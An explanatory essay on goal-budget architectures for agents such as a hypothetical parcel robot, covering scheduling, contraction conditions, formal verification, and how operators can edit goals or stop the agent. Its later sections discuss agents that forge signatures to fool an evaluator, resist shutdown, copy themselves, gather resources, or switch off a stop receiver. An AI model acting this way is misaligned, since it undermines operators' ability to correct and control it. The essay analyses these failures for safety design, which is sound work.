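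Being able to compute a system's next choice doesn't guarantee a good forecast of its longer-term behaviour. Suppose a rule sends a delivery robot to its charger when the battery falls below 20%. If the battery is at 25%, the designer knows that the robot will carry on with its delivery for now, but whether it delivers ten parcels by noon depends on the lift, the recipients and whatever other requests arrive. A forecast can also succeed when the next choice can't be computed, just as about half of a thousand coin tosses will be heads even though nobody can predict the next one.

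### Predictable shares from random choices

Operating systems have to divide a processor among programs, much as the robot has to divide its thinking among goals. Waldspurger and Weihl (1994), in *Lottery Scheduling*, gave each program a number of tickets and drew a winning ticket for each slice of processor time. If a program holds $t$ of the $T$ tickets in the draw, then

$$p = \frac{t}{T}, \qquad \text{expected wins in } n \text{ draws} = np, \qquad \text{expected wait} = \frac{1}{p} \text{ draws}$$

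where $p$ is its chance of winning a draw. The number of wins follows a binomial distribution, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$.

If the robot's stop goal has 10 of 100 tickets, its chance of winning the next draw is always 10%, so no observer can compute the next choice. In 100 draws it wins 10 times on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so 6 or 14 wins would be normal. In 10,000 draws, which take about 17 minutes at ten draws a second, it wins 1,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of 30. The typical error therefore falls from 30% of the expected number of wins to 3%.

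A good forecast over 17 minutes is little help to an operator who needs the robot to stop now, because more than four seconds may pass before the stop goal's next turn.

A goal's share also depends on which other goals are competing. If delivery has nothing to compute while the robot waits for the lift, its 60 tickets are not in the draw. Charging then has 30 of the remaining 40 tickets and gets 75% of the processor, and the stop goal gets 25%. To forecast the shares over a day, the designer has to know how much of the day each goal will spend waiting.

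Waldspurger and Weihl built a prototype for Mach 3.0, the core of an operating system. They found that it gave flexible and responsive control over the relative speeds of a wide range of applications, with about the same overhead as Mach's standard scheduler. In *Stride Scheduling* (1995), they replaced the draw with a fixed rule, under which each program waits for an interval inversely proportional to its tickets. With 60, 30 and 10 tickets, the robot's goals come up every 1.67, 3.33 and 10 turns, so every ten turns include six for delivery, three for charging and one for the stop command. An observer can therefore compute the next choice as well as the shares. They report that stride scheduling divides processor time much more accurately than the draw did and makes response times much less variable.

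#### Currencies within currencies

Lottery scheduling also lets a group of programs issue tickets in a currency of its own, which tickets in a more basic currency back. *Lottery Scheduling* values each ticket through the currency that it belongs to:

$$\text{value of a ticket} = V \times \frac{a}{A}$$

where $a$ is the amount on the ticket, $A$ is the total amount issued in that currency and $V$ is the value of the tickets that back it.

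Suppose 60 basic tickets back a delivery currency, and the delivery goal issues 100 delivery units to each of three subgoals. Each subgoal's units are worth 60 × 100/300 = 20 basic tickets. If the delivery goal issues 100 units to each of three more subgoals, each subgoal's units are worth 10 basic tickets. The stop goal still has 10 of the 100 basic tickets, a 10% share. When each subgoal instead received a copy of its parent's 60 units, three subgoals were enough to reduce the stop goal's share to below 4%.

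Nested currencies also let a designer forecast the stop goal's share without knowing how many subgoals the delivery goal creates or how it divides its units among them. This works only if the delivery goal can't issue basic tickets, which requires the same kind of protected code that Lenat and Baum relied on. Keeping groups separate can make allocation less flexible. *Tickets and Currencies Revisited* (Sullivan, Haas and Seltzer, 1999) proposes extensions to make it more flexible while keeping the groups separate.

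### When a small lead decides the outcome

In many attention economies, success increases a goal's budget, which makes the goal more likely to succeed again, whereas a program in a lottery scheduler doesn't gain tickets by winning a draw. Suppose delivery has 52 units and charging has 48, and in each round the goal with the larger budget wins and takes 5 units from the other, or whatever the other has left. Delivery wins every round, and charging has nothing left after ten rounds.

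| Goal | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliver parcels | 52 | 57 | 62 | 77 | 97 | 100 |
| Keep the battery charged | 48 | 43 | 38 | 23 | 3 | 0 |

If charging starts with 52 and delivery with 48, charging ends up with everything instead.

An observer can read every number here, compute every choice and, if nothing else happens, forecast the final result. But if delivery unexpectedly transfers 3 units to charging before the first round, charging starts with 51 and takes all 100. After five rounds, only a transfer of more than 27 units would change the outcome. The forecast is therefore least reliable at the start, when the designer is still choosing the numbers.

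Rent can limit the gap. Suppose that after each round both goals pay 20% of their holdings to the bank, which returns the proceeds in equal shares. A win widens the gap $g$ between the goals by 10 units, and the rent then shrinks it by a fifth:

$$g_{\text{next}} = 0.8\,(g + 10)$$

The gap settles at 40 units, with 70 for the leading goal and 30 for the other. At a rent of 10% the split is 95 to 5, and at 50% it is 55 to 45. Charging keeps some currency in all these cases, but the goal that started ahead stays ahead. If the richer goal also gets all the processing, charging gets none, whether it has 45 units or zero.

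Balance can return if the robot draws the winner by lottery, with chances proportional to the goals' holdings. When delivery has 52 units, it gains 5 with a probability of 52% and loses 5 with a probability of 48%. Its expected gain is 0.2, so the gap grows from 4 to 4.4 on average. At a rent rate of $r$, the average gap after a round is

$$g_{\text{next}} = 1.1\,(1 - r)\,g$$

which is smaller than $g$ whenever $r$ is above 1/11, or about 9%. At 5%, a lead tends to grow. At 20%, the average gap halves in under six rounds, and which goal started ahead soon stops mattering. Individual holdings still vary, with a standard deviation of about 8 units around 50.

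ECAN's logarithmic rent is less effective than proportional rent at stopping a small lead from growing, because richer Atoms pay a smaller proportion of their holdings. In this example, it would have to collect about 27% of all the currency in every round, three times as much as proportional rent would. Whether an economy returns to balance therefore depends on rates and formulas that don't appear in a list of goals and their holdings.

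### MetaMo's contraction condition

The 20% rent makes the effect of the starting point fade. MetaMo, the framework above OpenPsi's needs and urges, requires something similar of an agent's whole motivational state. Let $x$ and $y$ be two possible states, $F$ one full update and $d$ the distance between states. Mikeda and Goertzel give the condition as

$$d(F(x), F(y)) \le c \cdot d(x, y) + e, \qquad c < 1$$

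Imagine two copies of the parcel robot whose urges differ slightly and which experience the same events. Each update has to shrink the distance between them by the factor $c$, apart from an allowance $e$. If they start $d_0$ apart, then after $n$ updates

$$d_n \le c^n d_0 + e\,(1 + c + c^2 + \dots + c^{n-1})$$

The first term fades to zero, and the sum in brackets approaches $1/(1-c)$. In the long run, the copies can be at most

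$$\frac{e}{1-c}$$

apart. With $c = 0.8$ and $e = 0.02$, the limit is 0.1. Copies that start 0.5 apart are at most 0.42 apart after one update and 0.14 after ten. With $c = 0.98$ and the same $e$, the limit is 1, which is no restriction at all on an urge that runs from 0 to 1. So it isn't enough to know that $c$ is below 1.

Without the allowance $e$, this is the condition in the contraction mapping theorem, which guarantees the single resting state that Ikle’ and colleagues tried to establish for ECAN. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) uses the theorem to describe agents that rewrite themselves but keep their top-level goals. It models such an agent as a probability distribution over its possible states, so the distribution settles down even if the agent itself keeps changing.

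For agents whose goals should keep changing at a moderate pace, Goertzel also uses Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that a resting point exists but gives no general method for finding it. A forecaster therefore has to rely on approximate search methods. If the contraction condition holds, the forecaster can instead find where the agent will settle by simulating the update for long enough. Neither theorem guarantees that the agent will settle on goals the designer wants.

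#### Does slow change make an agent stable?

Mikeda and Goertzel have the agent move only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to each newly calculated state. This doesn't satisfy the condition by itself. Suppose the calculation of new states can stretch the distance between the two copies by a factor $L$. If both copies use the same $\alpha$, a full update can stretch it by

$$1 - \alpha + \alpha L$$

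With $L = 1.5$ and a cautious $\alpha$ of 0.07, the factor is 1.035, and a small difference can double in about 20 updates. With a bolder $\alpha$ of 0.56, the factor is 1.28, and the difference can double in about three updates, so caution delays the divergence but does not prevent it. If $L$ is 0.5, the factors are 0.965 and 0.72, so the cautious agent recovers from a disturbance more slowly.

Stability therefore depends on $L$, and hence on how the agent interprets situations and scores actions. Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they haven't fully connected their scoring rule to the contraction guarantee mathematically.

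#### Similar states, different actions

According to Mikeda and Goertzel, the condition rules out small disturbances that grow into large differences in behaviour within a few cycles. But it limits only the distance between states, and similar states can produce different actions. Suppose each copy of the robot goes to the charger if its charging urge exceeds its delivery urge, which is 0.50 for both. If one copy has a charging urge of 0.51 and the other 0.49, the first drives to the charger and the second to the fourth floor, although their urges differ by only 0.02. From then on they encounter different events, so the bound no longer applies to them.

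If each urge can differ by up to 0.1 between the two copies, a designer who wants both to act alike needs the stronger urge to lead by more than 0.2, because in the other copy it might be 0.1 lower and its rival 0.1 higher. The designer could count how often the robot chooses an urge with a lead of 0.2 or less.

Neither paper shows that a running agent meets the contraction condition. Goertzel says he has only roughly sketched his proofs. *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, a notice on Hyperon's forum, links to code for MetaMo, so developers could look for violations by starting two copies in slightly different states, feeding both the same recorded conversation and measuring whether the distance between their states shrinks. This test can't cover every pair of states, but a single pair that keeps moving apart would show the guarantee fails.

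### What can a proof cover?

*Formal verification* doesn't try to forecast which of many possible futures will happen. It checks whether a requirement holds in all of them. A designer might want to prove that whenever the robot believes the operator has pressed the stop button, it eventually brakes. In the notation of temporal logic, this is

$$\Box\,\big(\mathbf{B}\,\text{pressed} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{brake}\big)$$

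where $\Box$ means "always", $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $\mathbf{B}$ means "the agent believes".

BDI agents suit this method because their beliefs, goals and intentions are explicit data, so requirements can be written in terms of them. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes a checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), that reads these data directly. Many of the published examples use agents written in a BDI language called Gwendolen. AJPF runs the agent's program along one path to an end state, then backtracks and tries another, as *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) explains. It also recognises states it has already visited and avoids exploring them again.

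AJPF checks the code that the agent will actually run before the agent starts work, so the check doesn't slow the agent down. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends BDI agents partly for this reason. One example it gives is the requirement that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination. A proof that the agent meets this requirement covers its decisions, not its location. If the parcel robot's map is wrong, the robot can meet the requirement by stopping outside room 312 and believing it is at 412.

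*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) addresses this problem by giving each part of an inspection robot its own contract. The researchers use AJPF to check that the decision-making part meets its contract, and other methods can check the other parts. For the parcel robot, one contract might state that the navigation system reports the correct room. The proof about decisions then holds for the whole robot only if the navigation system meets that contract.

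The word "eventually" also sets no deadline. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) notes that Gwendolen handles an action's duration only by suspending the intention until the action ends, and that this is largely typical of BDI languages. A proof that the robot will eventually reach the charger therefore doesn't show that it will get there before the battery runs out.

The number of possible states limits how large a program the checker can handle. If the robot has 20 beliefs that can each be true or false, there are about a million combinations, and with 40 there are about a trillion. Most of these may never occur, but the checker has to explore those that can. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) criticises one existing checker for exploring the whole state space again for each requirement, and another for having no way to reduce it. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control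 architecture with reasoning* (2016) instead simplifies the agent's program so that it has fewer states. It then translates the program for PRISM, a checker that can calculate probabilities, such as the chance that a delivery succeeds. The agent can also query this model while it runs, to compare the likely consequences of its options.

### A copilot written in Soar

*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes a copilot for small urban aircraft, built in Soar. It handles takeoff, landing, aborted landings and GPS that becomes unreliable among tall buildings, but the pilot always makes the final decision.

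They first proved properties of the pilot and copilot as a team. For example, the sensor in use doesn't change if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable. These proofs assume that the pilot and copilot each meet their own requirements. To check that the copilot does, they automatically translated its Soar rules into input for a checker called nuXmv. They verified, among other properties, that the copilot doesn't switch sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees.

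They ran 24 queries about the sensor problem and 26 about the aborted landing. The longest took 67 execution steps for the sensor problem and 140 for the aborted landing. This is a narrow agent with a few set procedures, and the translation simplifies it further. Soar programmers can rank operators in many ways, but the translator recognises only whether an operator has priority.

Verification and simulation uncovered nine errors. Five were in the copilot's design, two in the translation, one in the copilot's requirements and one in the assumptions about the pilot. In one case, the rules covered throttle settings above and below 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, which let the throttle exceed its maximum of 1.0. The programmers had written those rules, but nobody had worked out what they would do together. A more worrying error, in the translation, gave a variable the wrong type, so nuXmv "proved" properties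 that were false. A proof about the translated model is evidence about the agent only if the translation is right.

#### What an open environment removes

Bhattacharyya and colleagues verified the copilot together with a template of the aircraft's behaviour, which they took from a flight simulator. Without the template, nuXmv found counterexamples. In one, the throttle was at its highest setting but the aircraft stayed at an altitude of zero. In another, the sensors failed but recovered before the copilot had diagnosed the fault. A designer can reasonably exclude the first case in normal flight, but a brief sensor fault is quite possible. By excluding such cases, the template makes the proof easier but narrows the situations to which the proof applies.

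People are part of the environment too. In *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) extended the project and removed the assumption that the pilot answers every alert. Two of the team's requirements then failed, one of which stated that the pilot responds. The other failed within two steps, when the copilot kept using an unreliable sensor although a reliable one had been available. The team also let the copilot change sensors by itself if the pilot doesn't respond within five seconds and the error is within a safety threshold.

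For the parcel robot, the equivalent assumptions might be that the lift comes within two minutes and that visitors step out of the way. The designer can prove that the robot never runs out of charge while these assumptions hold, but can only find out how often they hold by observing the building.

#### What learning removes

Once an agent learns, it may no longer be running the program that the researchers checked. The 2021 study left learning to future work. In *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Davis reports that the team later had the copilot learn how early the pilot wants a warning about a sensor, and again proved each requirement for the resulting system. So learning doesn't rule out a proof. If the robot can learn any charging threshold from 20% to 40%, for example, a designer might prove that no threshold in that range lets it run out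 of charge.

Ganeriwala and colleagues also limited what the copilot could learn. It never gives an alert when the error is in the normal range and always gives one when the error is in the safety-critical range. Between these ranges, it learns from the pilot's reactions through Soar's numeric preferences. The formal model requires the right judgement in both ranges but doesn't represent the learning algorithm, so the researchers checked the learned behaviour in simulation with a scripted pilot.

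The copilot displays what it has learned, but the published values are hard to reconcile with the pilot's preferences. The paper describes a pilot who wants no warnings about small or medium errors in the IMU, a motion sensor, yet the display shows a score of 0.95 for "warn" when the error is small. Either the copilot learned the wrong preference or the paper describes different runs, and the score alone doesn't show which.

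Chunking is harder to limit in advance than a threshold, because it adds new rules. In an earlier project, described in *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues had a Soar agent learn the best path through a pilot's checklists off-line. They formally verified the new rules before a second Soar agent used them in operation. If the parcel robot learned this way, it could practise new routes overnight, but if a lift broke down in the morning, the robot could not use a new rule for it until after the next round of checks.

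## Can people control the agent by editing its goals and budgets?

A proof covers only the program that researchers checked, so people also need ways to change the parcel robot's behaviour once it is at work. If its goals and budgets are readable, an operator can add or delete a goal, change a goal's funding, cap or tax the budgets that goals hold, or remove a command from the competition. Whether these edits work as intended depends on the architecture.

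### Changing the funding or adding a goal

Suppose the robot keeps reaching its charger with an almost empty battery, so the operator moves 20 units from delivery to charging. Delivery now has 40 units, charging 50 and the stop command 10. Under proportional sharing, charging's share of the cycles rises from 30% to 50%. Under winner-takes-all, it rises from 0% to 100%, and the robot stays at the charger until the numbers change again. A language-model agent applies no fixed rule to the numbers, so the operator can only make the edit and see how the agent behaves.

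The edit may also wear off. Suppose wages, rent and spreading close a fifth of the remaining gap between the holdings and their old balance in each cycle. After ten cycles, which take one second, charging has only about 2 of the extra 20 units left. To make a lasting change, the operator has to edit whatever refills the goal's holdings. In CogPrime, the operator could raise the lower end of the battery's target range from 40% to 50%, so that the system starts funding the charging goal earlier.

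Mechanisms that keep an agent stable can also delay corrections. Suppose a correction has to pass through the blending stage of Mikeda and Goertzel's conversational architecture. If the agent moves 7% of the remaining distance each cycle, it has made only about half of the correction after ten cycles. However, the architecture makes it easier to find the right number to edit. It records each action in abstract form, such as "empathize, then clarify", so an operator should be able to trace a remark back to the motivational state behind it.

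A new goal works only if the robot has the means to pursue it. If the operator adds "keep the lift doorway clear", the robot needs a way to detect that it is blocking the doorway and information about which of its actions lead to that. Without both, the goal uses processor time without changing the robot's behavior.

The operator also has to decide whether the new goal should be top-level. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for AI systems that stay benevolent as they improve themselves, Yudkowsky (2001) argues that programmers should never turn one of their own subgoals into a top-level goal for the AI, because the AI then loses the reason behind the goal. In his example, an AI whose top-level goal is to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture in mathematics, converts the solar system into computers, killing everyone. The operator of the parcel robot wants a clear doorway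 so that people can use the lift. A robot with "keep the doorway clear" as a top-level goal might refuse to hold the door for a paramedic, while one that derives it from "help people get around the building" would hold the door.

### A stop command that doesn't have to compete

If the robot draws goals by lottery, the stop goal's 10 units give it a 10% chance in each cycle, so the chance that it is still waiting after 20 cycles is

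$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

or about 12%. By then two seconds have passed, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has driven three metres.

Giving the stop goal more of the budget shortens the wait, but a fast response requires a large share. If the designer accepts at most a 1% chance that the goal is still waiting after five cycles, the goal needs a 60% chance of winning each cycle. It must therefore hold 60 of the 100 units at all times, even if the operator presses the button once a month. In NARS, priorities can't exceed 1, so a stop goal competing with a delivery goal at 0.6 and a charging goal at 0.3 can win at most 53% of the draws, which is less than the 60% it needs.

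An interrupt avoids the draw. A separate piece of code reads the stop button at the start of every cycle and, if someone has pressed it, cuts power to the wheels before the robot selects a goal. The delay is at most one cycle, in which the robot travels 15 centimetres before it starts to brake, and it stays the same however many goals the robot has. This requires several things of the architecture:

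- The check has to run on time. If one step of reasoning can take ten seconds, the check needs its own processor or a timer that breaks into the step.
- All commands to the wheels have to pass through the switch.
- The robot must not be able to edit the checking code, a precaution Lenat also needed with Eurisko.
- Stopping has to be safe wherever it happens. A robot that halts between the lift doors may need a routine that moves it clear first.

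An interrupt leaves the robot's goals unchanged. When the operator releases the button, the delivery goal still has 60 units and the robot sets off again. Even while its wheels have no power, the robot can send a message asking a colleague to carry the parcel upstairs. If the delivery was a mistake, the operator has to remove the goal.

### Deleting the parcel goal

Suppose the parcel goal has already given 20 units to the subgoal "get to the lift" when the operator deletes it. If the subgoal has no other income and pays 10% of its holding in rent each cycle, then after $n$ cycles it has

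$$20 \times 0.9^n$$

units. This falls below 5 after 14 cycles. If the robot ignores subgoals with fewer than 5 units, it stops heading for the lift after 1.4 seconds. With ECAN's logarithmic rent and the settings used earlier, the subgoal falls below 5 after 12 cycles and levels off near 3.

A small income is enough to keep the subgoal going. If the charging goal gives it half a unit per cycle, its balance never falls below 5. This may be what the operator wants, because the nearest charger might also be on the fourth floor. But an operator who sees only the subgoal's balance can't tell whether another goal is supporting it or the system hasn't finished processing the deletion, so the record also has to show where the subgoal's units come from.

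What else disappears with the parcel goal differs from design to design:

| Design | What goes with the goal | What may remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soar | Substates that were working on the delivery | Rules learned from earlier deliveries |
| BDI agent, under Harland and colleagues' rules | The delivery plan | The parcel in the robot's tray |
| CogPrime | Promises that the goal had not yet paid | Currency that it had already paid |
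| NARS | Only the goal itself | Derived goals, which NARS processes independently |
| Language-model agent | A line on the task list | Mentions of the delivery in the agent's log |

*The self-organization of goals* points out that in an ordinary program, a subroutine never outlives the routine that called it. In NARS, a subgoal can outlive the goal it was derived from, so deleting the parcel goal doesn't remove a subgoal such as "keep the lift on the ground floor". The operator has to find and delete each derived goal, and NARS may derive it again if another goal and the same belief still support it.

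### Subgoals with no value of their own

Yudkowsky's design deals with leftover subgoals by giving them no desirability of their own. A subgoal $E$ is desirable only to the extent that the system expects it to bring about something else it wants, $A$. All else being equal,

$$\text{desirability}(E) = P(E \text{ leads to } A) \times \big(V(A) - V(\text{not } A)\big)$$

where $V$ is the value of each outcome. If delivering the parcel is worth 50, leaving it undelivered is worth 10, and getting to the lift leads to delivery 90% of the time, then getting to the lift is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36. When the sender cancels the parcel, delivering it is worth no more than not delivering it. The value of getting to the lift drops to zero as soon as the system recalculates, without 14 cycles of rent.

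An action doesn't always inherit value from a goal, even if each step between them usually leads to the next. Taking the goods lift might usually get the robot to the fourth floor, and being on the fourth floor might usually lead to a delivery. But if the goods lift opens behind a locked door, taking it never leads to a delivery and should inherit no value. Yudkowsky treats subgoals as stored results that save computation. With unlimited computing power, the system could predict directly how well each action would serve its top-level goal, without using subgoals.

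His design has a single top-level goal, "Friendliness", which means benefiting people and not harming them. Everything else, including the AI's self-improvement, must be valued only as a means to that goal. For the parcel robot, this goal would replace the separate budgets of 60, 30 and 10. Charging would matter only because a charged robot is more useful to people.

Operators can therefore also influence the agent by making statements that change its beliefs about what leads to what. Yudkowsky calls these statements "programmer affirmations". In his example, an AI gives only a 10% chance to the idea that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects the programmers to tell it so 90% of the time if the idea is true, but only once in 10,000 times if it is false. When they do, its confidence rises to 99.9%. Operators could likewise teach the parcel robot that blocking the lift slows deliveries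 in the long run. But if the robot expected them to make such a claim 10% of the time when it was false, with the other figures unchanged, its confidence would rise to only 50%. Yudkowsky therefore warns programmers against exaggerating. An AI that finds one in five of their "99% certain" statements wrong will learn to read "99%" as 80%.

The design depends on the system promptly updating its subgoals when its beliefs change, which Wang thinks a system with limited resources can't always do. Yudkowsky himself describes how an update could miss a habit. In his example, a programmer asks an AI for the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks, and the AI gets used to starting its answer with "six". When the programmer asks at 7:13, it answers "six-thirteen".

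He proposes that the system record where each shortcut came from, so it can cancel the shortcut when the reason for it disappears. It should also check more carefully before actions with large effects, using rough measures such as how many grams of matter an action would affect. He expects small, harmless errors to appear long before catastrophic ones, and he expects an AI with the right goal to want to prevent both. That is plausible for mistakes the AI can recognise. But when the parcel robot parked in the lift doorway, its beliefs gave it no reason to look for a mistake, and parking there would not have scored highly on the amount of matter affected.

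People also disagreed about whether argument could settle such questions. In a mailing-list exchange, *Re: supergoal stability*, one participant compared goal systems to the weather and suspected that the real study of their stability would have to wait for AIs of about chimpanzee intelligence to experiment with. Someone replied that a Friendly AI isn't a blind process like the weather, because it has an intelligence that makes choices. But an experiment would still have to test whether those choices keep serving the original goal.

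### GOLEM and the outside evaluator

Derived desirability doesn't protect the top-level goal if the agent can rewrite its own program. In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) presents a "meta-architecture" that designers could wrap around many different AI systems. He argues that an agent inside it could become radically more intelligent and still keep its initial goals.

Goertzel had sketched a design with the same aim in *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010). The name comes from a friend's suggestion that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep reminding it of its goals. In the 2010 design, this is the job of a *Goal Evaluator*, which scores possible futures by how well they fulfil the goal and isn't part of the agent. The other parts work as follows:

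1. A *Searcher* looks for new programs that could run the agent.
2. A *Predictor* estimates how likely each candidate program is to lead to each possible future.
3. A *Tester* checks how well the Predictor would have done on records of the agent's past.
4. A fixed *Metaprogram* installs the candidate with the highest expected score. It also uses the Searcher to look for better Searchers and Predictors, and divides computing resources among these searches.

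The expected score of a program $p$ is

$$\sum_w P(w \mid p)\, G(w)$$

where $w$ is a possible future and $G(w)$ is the Goal Evaluator's score for it. The goal includes preserving this whole arrangement, so futures without it score badly.

Suppose the parcel robot's current program has an expected score of 0.80. A new program would score 0.90, but the Predictor estimates a 30% chance that it will overwrite the Goal Evaluator. If futures with an overwritten evaluator score zero, the new program's expected score is 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63, and the Metaprogram rejects it. If the Predictor instead estimates a 5% chance, the expected score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the Metaprogram installs it. The Tester is unlikely to catch an error in that estimate because it relies on past records, and the robot has never overwritten its evaluator.

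Goertzel conjectured in 2010 that one could prove the agent would maintain the architecture if the Goal Evaluator worked correctly and nobody tampered with the hardware. He gave no proof, only what the abstract of *GOLEM* calls an "informal but careful argument". He acknowledged that a practical version would use heuristic searches, and that it wasn't clear how strong the assumptions about them would have to be.

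Tim Tyler, commenting on *Chinese Parent Theorem*, thought the first thing to prove was that the agent wouldn't "wirehead", or get high scores by interfering with its own scoring. Goertzel replied that it could do this only by changing the architecture or the evaluator, which the proof would rule out. But an agent can also exploit an evaluator it leaves intact. If the Goal Evaluator counts a parcel as delivered when the log contains a signature, a program that forges signatures will score well.

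Another commenter, Bob Mottram, objected that any goal more elaborate than survival eventually breaks down in a changing world. Goertzel was inclined to agree about the long run. He thought updating goals while keeping their spirit was harder than preserving their exact content. He suggested, among other things, an evaluator that follows the changing views of a population of people. But if the evaluator has the same architecture as the agent, it needs its own evaluator, and the chain of evaluators has to end with a person or some other kind of system.

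The Goal Evaluator is the obvious place for an operator to edit a goal in such a system, but the agent has a reason to prevent the edit if its goal includes keeping the evaluator as it is. To avoid this, the designer would have to give good scores to futures in which authorised people have changed the evaluator. Yudkowsky listed preserving the current top-level goals among the subgoals an AI should *not* have, because the programmers might have got those goals wrong.

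### Goals that repair themselves

GOLEM concerns changes that an agent makes to itself. In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel also considers damage and forgetting, and asks what happens if someone deletes the sentence that states an agent's goal. He argues that in most current AI systems nothing would bring the goal back. In his terms, an agent "possesses" a goal if its other processes would rebuild both the goal and its influence over behaviour. He compares this to a person's honesty, which is spread across habits, memories and relationships.

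In the version Goertzel proposes for Hyperon, each core value has its own region of the knowledge store, which also holds the memories the agent learned it from and the links through which it affects decisions. If part of a region is damaged, repair rules rebuild it from what remains. A "dial" measures how far the agent is from fully possessing the goal. He shows mathematically that the drift stays limited if, between changes, repair lowers the dial by more than the next change and any new damage together raise it.

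Suppose the agent loses a goal when a running total reaches 1. Each change adds 0.05 to the total, and repair then removes 20% of it, so the total never rises above 0.25. If repair removes only 4%, the agent loses the goal after about 40 changes of the same size. Goertzel points out that an adversary could cause this without touching the goal, by depriving the repair process of attention. An operator could do the same by accident when moving units to delivery. Goertzel therefore recommends guaranteeing repair a minimum budget "from above" so that it doesn't have to compete.

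The same mechanism makes deletion less reliable. If the operator discovers that a core value was a mistake and deletes it, the repair rules may restore it. Goertzel's design includes a "gate" that vets deliberate changes, so an authorised deletion could go through the gate and also remove the supporting memories and repair rules. He also proposes damaging copies of an agent in a sandbox to measure how well each goal recovers. An operator could use such tests to learn which deletions will last, but Goertzel had not yet run the experiments when he described them.

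### Subgoals that many goals pay for

Some subgoals outlast a deletion because they help with almost any goal. Omohundro (2008) argues that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines and acquire resources unless its designers took special precautions. Nobody has to program these behaviours in. Staying on, for example, helps a robot whether its goal is to win at chess or deliver parcels.

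In an agent with budgets, many goals can fund such a subgoal, just as delivery and charging both funded "get to the lift". Suppose the parcel robot forms the subgoal "get a second charger". The delivery goal promises it 12 units, the charging goal 15, and each of ten requests for directions 2. Even the stop goal promises 3, because a robot with a flat battery can't receive the operator's commands. The total is 50 units, although no single goal promises more than 15. Deleting the delivery goal still leaves 38, and every new goal is likely to add more.

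Yudkowsky had discussed these "convergent subgoals" in 2001 and concluded that they were "not a killer problem for Friendly AI". A subgoal that helps with most goals still can't override the particular goal that makes it valuable. If the robot's top-level goal is to help people, the harm of taking the second charger from someone's wheelchair counts against that plan. Some goals also don't lead to the usual subgoals. For example, an AI with a task it can complete once and for all has no reason to continue existing afterwards.

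His reply depends on the top-level goal covering everything that matters. He accepts that an AI whose goal takes no account of people might convert the whole solar system for a tiny gain, and says this is the main reason to make sure the first superintelligence is Friendly. Similarly, a parcel robot whose only goals are delivery, charging and stopping has no goal that covers wheelchairs.

Goertzel objects that arguments like Omohundro's concern agents no one has built and properties no one can measure. But researchers could measure part of Omohundro's claim in an agent with budgets. They could count how many goals fund each subgoal, then add new goals and check whether the count rises more for subgoals for getting resources than for others.

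#### Caps and taxes

A cap of 25 units on any single item would halve the funding of "get a second charger". But if the robot also forms the subgoals "get a spare battery" and "get a socket in the lobby", the three subgoals could each receive 20 units, 60 in total, without reaching the cap. To prevent this, the system would have to recognise which subgoals belong together and apply the cap to the whole group, much as nested currencies limit the total that a goal's subgoals can spend.

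A tax on large holdings is less rigid. Suppose the charger subgoal receives 4 units per cycle and loses 10% of its holding to rent, so the holding settles at 40. If it also loses half of everything above 20 to the tax, the holding settles at about 23. A sudden influx can still lift it well above that for a few cycles, which helps when a goal such as charging briefly needs a lot of attention because the battery is nearly empty. The tax applies to real emergencies and unwanted subgoals alike, so the designer may need to exempt some goals.

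Both measures limit how much the robot thinks about a subgoal, but some actions take very little thought. Ordering a second charger might take one message that uses 2 units. A designer who doesn't want the robot to buy equipment has to deny it permission to place orders, using code that doesn't take part in the competition.

### Can an agent want to accept correction?

Outside code can stop the robot's wheels, but the robot may still plan to keep the operator from pressing the stop button. One response is to give the robot a goal of accepting correction. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and his co-authors studied an agent with a shutdown button and found it hard to reconcile such a goal with the agent's other goals.

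Suppose the robot expects 36 units of value from continuing its delivery. If stopping on command is worth 10, it gains 26 by preventing the operator from pressing the button. If stopping is worth 50, it gains 14 by provoking the operator to press it. To remove both incentives, the designer can add a correction to the value of stopping:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}] & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

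Here $U_N$ is the value of normal operation and $U_S$ is the value of shutting down. With an expected $U_S$ of 10, shutting down is now worth 10 + 36 − 10 = 36, the same as continuing.

The robot is now indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working. If the receiver for the stop signal uses a little battery power, the robot does slightly better by switching the receiver off. It also has no reason to build a stop button into any helper program it writes. Soares and his co-authors concluded that nobody had yet shown that any proposal met all their requirements.

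Making the robot value stopping as a way to help people doesn't solve the problem either, because once it is confident that the operator is wrong, it no longer expects stopping to help. For such cases Yudkowsky suggests "injunctions", rules that an AI follows even when its own calculations favour breaking them. Suppose that when the robot concludes it should ignore the button, it is right four times out of five and gains 1 unit each time. The fifth time, it injures someone and loses 100 units. Ignoring the button then loses 19.2 units on average, so the robot does better to obey even though its judgement is usually right. But Yudkowsky notes that an AI whose goals have already gone wrong may not care about injunctions. He sees them mainly as a way for an AI that still shares its programmers' aims to help guard against failures in its later versions.

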